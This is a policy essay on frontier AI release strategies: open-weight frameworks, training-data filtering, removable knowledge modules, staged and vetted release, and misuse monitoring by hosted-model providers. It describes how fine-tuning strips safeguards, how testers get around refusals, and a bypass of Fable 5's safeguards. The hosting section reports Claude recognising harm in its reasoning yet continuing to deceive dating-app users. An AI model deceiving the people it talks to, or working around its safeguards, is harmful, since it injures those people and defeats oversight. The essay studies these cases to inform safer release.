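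Two other changes matter more. The 2025 cyber scenario required a model to break into a fully patched corporate network protected by the best available practices. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, said this threshold seemed very high. The 2026 scenario describes a target with security typical of its kind, so a weaker model could meet it. Meta also changed its baseline. Both versions cover only outcomes that attackers could not already achieve with existing tools, but the 2026 version specifies tools "without access to general-purpose AI". Under the old wording, Meta could have counted a competitor's open model among the existing tools. The new wording largely answers the objection about a creeping baseline.

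Under the 2026 framework, testers of open weights should assume that attackers will train the model further, and should give it specialised training themselves to find the upper limit of its abilities. This makes the promise to deploy with safeguards hard to keep. Meta's example of an acceptable result for biology is a model that gives safe responses to at least 80 per cent of the prompts in one benchmark, and to 40 per cent when testers use known tricks to get around refusals. Such figures help in judging the safety of a hosted model, but are of little use once attackers have the weights. Meta would probably still have to keep a high-risk model unpublished unless it removed the dangerous knowledge from the model, for example by filtering the training data.

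It is hard to tell how Meta applied the first version of its framework. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released Llama 4 in 2025 without a public assessment against the framework, which did not commit it to publish one. Meta now promises a report with every release that the framework covers. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the first report, for Muse Spark. The announcement describes monitoring the model's live traffic, which only a host can do, so this case shows little about how Meta would decide whether to publish weights.

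*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down Google DeepMind's framework for formally allowing the company to justify a deployment by how little risk it adds relative to competitors' models. It also gave every company less than 25 per cent for defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could verify. Such definitions are hard to write partly for scientific reasons. Meta acknowledged in 2025 that evaluators had no definitive numerical measure of how much a model helps an attacker, and left the final assessment to senior staff. A threshold that relies on staff judgement can still constrain a company that wants to follow it, but outsiders would struggle to show that the company had broken it.

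Tse and colleagues also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best hosted models. A model that surpasses them gets the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well behind them needs only simplified evaluation. This spares small developers unnecessary expense, but it again measures models against a baseline that moves as hosted models change. If the best hosted models are dangerous enough, a model well behind them may be dangerous too. The framework's fixed red lines guard against this only if the simplified evaluation can detect when a model crosses one.

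### Opening models in tiers

In *Beyond the Binary* (written in July 2025, republished in February 2026), Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels propose tiers in which access to weights depends on demonstrated safety. They argue that developers should not have to choose between publishing weights to everyone and keeping them entirely private.

Under the proposal, most models would stay fully open. If a model exceeded a risk threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it. The proposal cites UK Biobank, which already shares sensitive medical data with approved researchers on similar terms. Other users could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

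Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to lead the work on thresholds and test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity, because leaving each company to decide for itself leads to inconsistent decisions. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its hosted model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek meanwhile offered the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. General scores don't measure ability with weapons, as the researchers partly concede, so the comparison does not prove that R1 was equally dangerous, but it does show why a common test would be useful.

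The proposal describes who should set the thresholds but doesn't set any. Like a limit on total risk, it would also need wide participation.

### The dispute of July 2026

On July 24, 2026, while US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, technology companies published a letter, hosted by NVIDIA, in support of open weights. The companies claim that openness helps defenders because many independent teams can find and fix weaknesses, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". According to Axios, Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not.

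Many of the signatories profit from open weights, and Axios pointed out that Anthropic makes money by selling access to models that only it controls. But OpenAI has much the same business and signed the letter, so financial interest is not the whole explanation.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied within days. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. He added that the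 testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

The letter's argument is most convincing for software. Defenders can use the same model as attackers to find flaws, and can often repair them within days. They may also need a model that they control, as Hugging Face did when hosted models refused to analyse the records of an attack on it. Nobody can strengthen people's immunity that quickly. Amodei's example is a prediction, which he presents as a worry that testing should settle, but biological defence is slower than attack.

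AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (August 2025) argues that governments should restrict open models only on confident evidence of a risk that they cannot reduce at lower cost. It also argues that vague rules on liability or licensing favour hosted models, whose developers can comply more easily, and could leave the economy renting essential tools from a few companies. The argument relied partly on a judgement that the best models at the time gave attackers only negligible advantages, and models have improved a great deal since.

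Even so, AI Frontiers would accept a requirement that developers of the most advanced models obtain outside evaluations before release and document their decisions. The industry letter also praises rigorous evaluation. There is thus more agreement about testing than about what to do when the results are uncertain. Developers cannot recall published weights, so waiting for demonstrated harm is much riskier with weights than with a product that can be recalled.

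Tests of a model can show whether it helps a novice with a dangerous procedure, but not how fast a country could produce a vaccine, which depends on the country's factories, regulators and hospitals. A developer deciding whether to publish would need estimates of both to judge who gains from the model.

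## Removing dangerous abilities before publication

If tests show that a model is too dangerous to publish, its developer can train a version that lacks the dangerous ability and publish that instead. The limit is then in the weights, so it applies to every copy, including those held by people who never read the licence.

### Refusing and not knowing

Suppose somebody asks two language models how to make a virus spread more easily between people. The first learned about the subject in training, and its developer then trained it to refuse such questions. The second was trained without the relevant papers. Neither gives a useful answer, but the first still has the information in its weights.

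Fine-tuning can undo the first model's refusals fairly easily, because the model still contains the relevant knowledge. The second model lacks that knowledge, so an attacker has to train it on the subject, which takes suitable texts, computing time and enough expertise to tell whether the answers are right.

Developers can also try to erase knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Özcan and colleagues think it too early to dismiss the idea, but report criticism that it weakens useful abilities or is easy to get around. Much of what seems erased is only suppressed. According to O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, attackers could consistently undo the existing tamper-resistance techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often fewer. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model has processed a small batch of text.)

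### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, most of them from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), removed the knowledge earlier, by filtering the training text. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text, using all of the text for some models and a filtered version for others.

The filter had two stages. In the first, a program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Another language model had compiled the list from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The program kept any document with fewer than two of these terms. This let through more than 90 per cent of the collection and took very little computing. In the second stage, a small language model read the flagged documents and estimated how likely each was to contain hazardous knowledge. The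 researchers had trained this classifier on about 198,000 labelled examples to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology. Running it took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

The researchers' stronger filter removed every document the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. This cut 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training set and 9.36 per cent in a smaller set used at the end of training. A weaker filter also used the classifier on the smaller set and removed 4.96 per cent of it. The classifier therefore cleared almost half of the flagged documents in that set, which suggests that the stronger filter discards a lot of harmless science.

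To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. The original test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also wrote a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on the harder version. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but still better than chance.

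The filtered models showed no measurable loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. This is encouraging, but the models were small, and few biologists would choose them for their work. Designing a vaccine also requires some of the same virology as designing a weapon, and general tests will barely detect the loss of that knowledge.

### How long the ignorance lasts

To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text the filter was meant to exclude. The filtered models still had much less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered model. Safeguards added after training had failed more than ten times sooner.

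They also fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, as a company might when adapting a model to its own documents. The filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge. The comparison models had a safeguard called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous material. That safeguard quickly stopped working, even though the articles had nothing to do with biology. Filtering therefore also protects against users accidentally disabling a safeguard.

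However, each attack run took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, whereas OpenAI's test of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. The experiment shows that a filtered model resists a hobbyist or a small group with a ready-made collection of papers, but a well-funded laboratory could keep training for much longer.

The filtered models could also use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract in each prompt, and the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and a model with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either one. No defense the researchers tried worked when an attacker fine-tuned the model and also put the answer in the prompt.

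This weakness matters less if a web search can find the information, because the attacker could then have read it without a model, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. However, a model may still explain a difficult paper to someone who couldn't follow it alone. Filtering gives the most protection when the material is scattered or hard to find, because the attacker must then collect it.

The researchers also replaced some of the missing biology text with false biology, hoping to make the model harder to retrain. This failed, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of hazardous knowledge. They suspect that even false text made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

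Some companies filter their data too, but they disclose little about it. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in its gpt-oss documentation that it had filtered harmful content from the training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. In OpenAI's tests, a maliciously trained gpt-oss was still generally the strongest open-weight model in biology. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI removed or how an unfiltered gpt-oss would have scored, so they can't tell whether the filter was too weak or the model would have been considerably more dangerous without it.

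### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot applied the idea to hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that it was available for download in early November. During development, Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it this. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company attributed the improvement to some security material in the general training text and some security exercises among the tasks the model practised by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming material.

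It then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code chosen by the model. The version without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

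Few developers publish a with-and-without comparison like this. Removing the data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but this effect was small next to the model's overall progress. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have gained about 57 points over K3, and the cuts reduced that gain by about a sixth. The other 48 points came from training that excluded the security material, so most of the new hacking skill probably came with better programming and general problem-solving.

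The comparison is weaker evidence of what thorough filtering could achieve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3. It therefore started from weights already trained on whatever K3's data contained about security, whereas the models in *Deep Ignorance* were never trained on the documents that were filtered out. Moonshot's two scores also don't measure how quickly someone could recover the lost 9.5 points by fine-tuning the released weights on security data, which is easy to find.

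Government testers have since found that the released model, K3.1 Pro, is strong at hacking. In July 2026, NIST published an evaluation of the older K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. On a simulated corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a hosted Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed the hardest network.

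In *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), Moonshot describes its aim as not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower goal than a harmless model. It said that K3.1 Pro remained behind hosted models that had been public for at least three months, and AISI's result is consistent with this. But this standard has the creeping-baseline problem, since it loosens whenever hosted models improve. The cuts also did little to limit what attackers could download. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on Moonshot's own test, so switching to that model would give an attacker about half of the points that the cuts removed.

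### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering produces a single model with a fixed set of abilities. A developer who wanted to publish a model without advanced virology and offer vaccine researchers one with it would have to train both, which would be enormously expensive for a leading model. In his July 2026 statement on open weights for Anthropic, Amodei mentioned a possible way around this, which Anthropic developed with the research company AE Studio.

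Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the method, called GRAM. The researchers add a module to the model for each sensitive subject. Each module is a group of extra neurons, which are small units of calculation with their own weights. When the model trains on a text about virology, it uses all its existing knowledge to process the text, but only the weights in the virology module change. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in that module, and the developer can delete the module before publishing the rest of the model. The developer can keep the complete model on its own servers for trusted users. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues had already tried a similar way of confining hazardous knowledge to removable weights.

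During training on general text, the model also sometimes runs with a randomly chosen module switched on. AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* explains that this helps the model perform well with different combinations of modules. The main experiment had four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an obscure programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each can be present or absent, so one training run gave 16 possible models.

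Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering the subject out from the start, and did not harm the model's general performance. To simulate an attack, the researchers then fine-tuned the reduced models on a small set of harmful texts. A deleted subject was roughly as hard to restore as a filtered one, whereas a model that had undergone unlearning recovered the subject easily. The results held at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and the gap between models with and without a module widened as size increased.

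All of these results measure how well a model predicts text. AE Studio expresses them as a "compute ratio", the share of an ordinary model's training run needed to predict a subject equally well. A ratio of 0.5 for virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model halfway through training. The ratio is a sensible way to compare models of different sizes, but predicting virology papers is quite different from helping with an experiment.

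The gap is wider for hacking. A model without its cybersecurity module may be poor at predicting articles about security but still good at finding flaws in source code, because it learned to read code elsewhere. Moonshot's experience shows that this is a real possibility. Anthropic acknowledges that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. It describes the work as preliminary, has not used the method in any Claude model, and isn't sure it ever will. The largest model in the experiments was also several hundred times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

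### Which harms depend on missing knowledge

Removing an ability works best when the harm requires specialised knowledge that appears in a small, recognisable part of the training data and that most users never need. Biological weapons fit this description fairly well. A blocklist can find most of the relevant papers, and a model trained without them can still write a contract or teach algebra. Hacking fits less well, because a programmer who repairs a flaw has to understand it much as someone who exploits it does. A developer could probably reduce hacking ability much further than Moonshot did, but at some point the model would become worse at programming, which is one of the main reasons people want the model.

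Removing dangerous abilities doesn't work for discrimination, which relies on ordinary ones. An employer who wants to reject applicants with foreign names can ask a model to sort their CVs. The model only has to read, recognise names and make a list, and a researcher auditing the employer for bias would need the same abilities. Filtering out texts about discrimination would leave these abilities intact and might make the model worse at noticing discriminatory requests.

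Surveillance is also hard to prevent by filtering training data, because it relies on ordinary skills. If police ask a model to find critics of the government in thousands of intercepted messages, it needs the same skills as a model sorting a shop's customer complaints. The police supply the sensitive information in the messages, and *Deep Ignorance* found that filtered models can use information they are given. The task is harmful because of who is reading whose messages, which a developer can't remove from the training data.

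## Releasing in stages and to vetted groups first

When developers can't remove a dangerous ability without damaging the model, or want to keep it because defenders need it, they can still use a staged release. They give access to a small group, or give everyone a weaker version, and watch what happens before going further. According to NTIA, the purpose is to gain time for safety research and to let the risks of one stage become apparent before the next.

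### How a staged release works

The first users should be people who can use the model to learn or fix a lot and are unlikely to abuse it, such as safety researchers or companies that maintain widely used software. While they use it, the developer looks for misuse, ways around the safeguards, and abilities that its own tests missed. The developer should also decide beforehand what evidence would justify moving to the next stage and what evidence would rule it out. Without such criteria, it will probably go ahead on the planned date unless something dramatic happens.

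A developer can stage a release by publishing stronger versions over time, admitting wider groups of users or loosening the form of access, and it learns something different from each. Publishing weaker versions first shows the developer how people use them, but it still has to guess what people would do with a stronger one. Admitting wider groups to a single model avoids that guess, because the first users have the same model as later ones. However, the developer picked those first users for their trustworthiness, so their good conduct is weak evidence about everyone else. Hosting a model before publishing its weights shows how the public uses it with safeguards on, but not what people will do once they can fine-tune those safeguards away.

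Stages have no standard length. Solaiman (2023) estimated in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that substantial research into a system's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. By that measure, the twelve days between the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hosted version and the release of its weights were very short.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes coherent paragraphs, but published only a small version with 124 million weights. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI published a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

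In August, OpenAI announced that four research organisations were studying the two largest versions, including the one it had not published. Cornell University examined how easily generated text misleads people, and the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could detect text from fine-tuned versions of the model.

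Some of the early results were discouraging. In the Cornell research, 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked some of the generated samples. Detectors were accurate in the low to mid 90s per cent, while OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9 per cent or more. The difference matters because most text is genuine. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-made and a detector is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds. It catches 95 of the machine-made articles but also flags 495 genuine ones. At 99.9 per cent, it would flag about 10 genuine articles.

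By November the Middlebury researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI published the full model anyway, partly because it had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse. It also relied on a Cornell survey in which people rated the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, only slightly more than the 6.72 of the version already public. The May version had scored 6.07, and the increase from that score was more than four times as large. The baseline had again crept up, here within a single developer's release plan.

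OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its plans, but it did not specify how bad either would have to be. Its search for misuse was limited because people were running the published versions on their own machines. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

Critics also objected that others could rebuild the model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, and NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion weights. Other developers released larger language models before November, but OpenAI said it was continuing its staged release partly to give researchers a complete test case. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the intent but told MIT Technology Review that he doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted".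 Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied that the field would need precedents for handling high-stakes research and had to create them.

It is hard to show that the nine-month delay prevented any harm. Clark's argument has held up better. Etzioni's own institute, working with the University of Washington, withheld the large versions of its Grover model, and Hugging Face and AI21 Labs also held back large models that year.

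### The gradient of release

Irene Solaiman, lead author on OpenAI's GPT-2 report, later arranged the release options on a gradient with six levels. A system can be fully closed, released gradually, hosted on a website, offered through an API, downloadable, or fully open with its data and code. More open release lets more people examine and adapt the system but leaves the developer with less control. Gradual release differs from the other levels because it is a way of moving between them.

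A leak can also make a model more widely available before its developer intends. Stability AI first hosted Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release.

The gradient describes what a developer makes available, not what people can practically use. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a good interface can let malicious users with few computer skills use either a hosted or an open-weight model. A hosted chatbot may therefore reach more unskilled attackers than published weights that need a rack of expensive chips to run, though the chatbot's developer can respond to what it sees them doing.

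### Gated weights and the LLaMA leak

Hosted access isn't enough for researchers who need to inspect or alter a model's weights. A developer can instead send the weights to approved applicants, as Meta did in February 2023 with LLaMA, the first model in its Llama family. By early March, somebody had posted them online for anyone to download. Meta's takedown requests did not stop the copies from spreading.

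Vetting applicants more carefully makes each one less likely to leak the model's weights, but a single leak is enough to defeat the restriction. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 100 recipients and a 0.1 per cent risk for each, that is about 10 per cent. With 1,000 recipients it is 63 per cent. The real risks are unknown and recipients are not equally careful, but the weights would probably leak eventually from a programme large enough to serve most academic researchers. Gating is therefore better suited to a short delay, or to a few institutions with strong security, than to keeping a popular model's weights secret for years.

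### Claude Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at hacking, to wider groups over time. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would restrict the model to defensive work by selected organisations because it lacked safeguards strong enough for general release.

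The first group had roughly 50 members. Eleven were launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and the others built or maintained critical software. All used the model through hosted services, so none received the weights.

The restrictions failed almost immediately. Members of a Discord group told Bloomberg they got into the model on the day it was announced, before the US cybersecurity agency CISA had access, as Tech Brew (2026) noted. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems. The incident was less serious than the LLaMA leak because a host can close an account, but it shows that checks must cover suppliers as well as users.

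In May, Anthropic reported in its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. People checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical, and found that 90.6 per cent were real and 62.4 per cent were in fact high or critical.

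Repair was also much slower than discovery during the first stage. Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to Project Glasswing, adding sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic selected them all based on how much damage an attack on their software could do, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those admitted, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

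A week later Anthropic released the next generation as two models, Mythos 5 for the restricted group and Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 had safeguards that diverted some risky requests about hacking and biology to a weaker model.

Within days, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were both offline. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access, apparently after learning of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all customers, but disputed the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Two weeks later the government let trusted cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed offline (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). A developer can return to an earlier release stage like this only while it keeps control of the weights.

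In August Anthropic began to share Mythos 5's results more widely than the model itself. Customers of its Claude Security product could have the model scan their own code, and other security companies began building it into their tools. Customers receive a suggested patch or an alert but cannot ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access. That is plausible, although a precise description of a flaw can help an attacker if the tool lets someone scan code that others are running.

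### The checks on applicants

In October 2026 Anthropic replaced its short list of partners with an application process. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its public models "block most cyber work", including some legitimate work. People who pass the checks get Mythos models and looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers:

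| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Main checks | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration; basic account security | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | Evidence of professional testing work; staff background checks and controlled devices | Up to 75 |
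| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | An in-depth review with the US government, and tighter device security | Up to 25 |

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest tier within two days and for the middle tier within two weeks, though high demand has slowed those reviews. It normally keeps members' data to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time. It still forbids some acts in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Security firms need separate approval to use the model for clients.

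OpenAI similarly vets security researchers and organisations, and gives those it approves a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards so they can find bugs and study malware, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

Vetting now extends beyond cybersecurity. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on November 9 to approved security and life-science organisations. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos as the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, but without Fable's cyber and biology safeguards.

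### Anthropic's pause on general release

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, made ending the pause conditional on better filters against misuse. This condition is more useful than a date, but Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough. A pause on general release also still lets the company give new models to vetted customers.

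Anthropic announced a six-week delay for its latest frontier model to give researchers time to develop new protections. Amodei said he could extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

Amodei expects other companies to copy visibly responsible practices, partly because they compete for the same staff. Other developers did copy GPT-2's staged release, which gives this some support. But a developer that published an equally capable model during the pause between stages would still remove much of the pause's protective value.

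### Whether anyone uses the time

Staged release helps only if someone makes good use of the time before the next stage and no rival publishes an equally capable model first. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights seven months after Project Glasswing began, and AISI found that the model performed as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Defenders therefore had a real but short head start.

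Defenders with early access used part of their head start. Firefox users are safer because of the flaws Mozilla fixed, whichever model an attacker later downloads. The figures for open-source software are less reassuring. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic answers that it cannot publish unpatched flaws without helping attackers, and that many of its reports were still within the customary 90 days for repair. Both points are reasonable, but there was still a backlog, and outsiders could not check most of the company's totals.

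Schneier, a security expert, also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he was right, withholding it protected very little. Anthropic accepts that public models can find many flaws but says that Mythos was better at finding the most sophisticated ones and turning them into working attacks. AISI's tests support the claim about working attacks, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multistep attacks.

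A few months' delay is most useful when defenders can make a permanent repair in that time, as they can with many software flaws. Biological defences usually take longer to develop, so a short delay would mainly be useful for testing the model and its safeguards. A delay also gives people time to improve systems for reporting harassment, but not to make potential victims permanently safe from it.

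### Who gets left out

Vetting also gives some organisations a commercial advantage. Axios described AI companies as cybersecurity's "kingmakers", because access to the best models now helps determine which security firms can compete. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The developer has a financial interest too, since selective access lets it sell a model it considers too dangerous to release publicly.

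Choosing organisations whose failure could affect 100 million people favours large ones. This is reasonable at first, because repairing a flaw in Linux also protects a small hospital outside Project Glasswing, provided the hospital installs the update. The argument weakens as the programme continues, because small organisations have their own code and networks to defend. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools.

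The October tiers address part of the complaint. An independent researcher can now apply for Defense Access with a passport and a paid account, and a small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a year-old business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Individuals still cannot get access to the middle tier, however skilled they are. The US government's role in reviewing the top tier may also discourage foreign operators of critical systems from applying.

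*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like Glasswing. A board that ranked applicants by the damage an attack on them could do would still admit many of the same large companies first. But it could reserve places for small firms and critical researchers without the developer's permission.

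## API-only access

A company that opens its hosted model to the public can't examine millions of customers as closely as it examines applicants to a vetted programme, so it mostly has to judge what people type. Its ability to enforce a ban therefore depends on whether it can recognise the forbidden use from the text.

### Two requests to a hosted model

Suppose a criminal asks a hosted model to write ransomware, and an immigration agency uses the same model to decide asylum claims with no official involved. StarCoder's licence forbids both uses, and in this example the host's acceptable use policy does too.

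Each request is tied to an account, for which the host usually has an email address and payment details, and sometimes asks for more. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check, so far required only in a few cases, in which users photograph a government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Such checks help keep out people the host has already banned, but they don't reveal what anyone plans to do. Criminals can also use someone else's account. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), hackers used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations.

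An immigration agency that bought its software from a contractor may have no account with the model's host, since its requests arrive under the contractor's name. Anthropic lets business customers choose whether to send an ID for each of their users, and asks that any ID obscure the user's identity. The host may therefore see that one user sends thousands of requests without knowing that the user is an immigration agency.

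A filter then checks the request. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company runs several classifiers at once, each a version of its own model that looks for one kind of violation. A plain request for ransomware is easy to recognise, and the host can block it or add instructions that steer the model towards a safe answer. The asylum request contains an applicant's life story and asks for an assessment. A lawyer preparing the applicant's case could send the same text, and the text doesn't show whether an official will review the answer.

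If the filter lets a request through, the model can still refuse it. A host can make refusals depend on the user's record, which is impossible with a downloaded model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes training GPT-6 Astra to refuse more borderline requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. But a criminal with a clean record can disguise a request for ransomware by asking for a backup program that encrypts files, then write the ransom note without help.

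Another filter can check the answer as the model generates it and stop it partway. This catches some of the malware that disguised requests would otherwise produce. It is much less useful against disinformation, because a false news story looks like a true one, and against discrimination, because the answer may be only a ranked list of job applicants.

Hosts also log requests and look for patterns that no single request reveals. Anthropic uses software to summarise individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for each account. This can expose an influence operation whose posts look harmless one at a time. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes such an operation asking ChatGPT for routine help, such as writing code to automate logins and removing links from text. Its members also had ChatGPT polish their work reports, which revealed details of how the operation protected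 itself.

Some schemes are hard to detect even from the logs. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps in which Claude, posing as real people, wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The operators' instructions read like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Hosts sometimes need outside help. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a tip from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

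When reviewers find a violation, the host can warn the user, slow the account down or close it. A criminal runs this risk from the first request, but an immigration agency may never face it unless an insider or a journalist reveals how the agency makes decisions.

### Enforcement without a court

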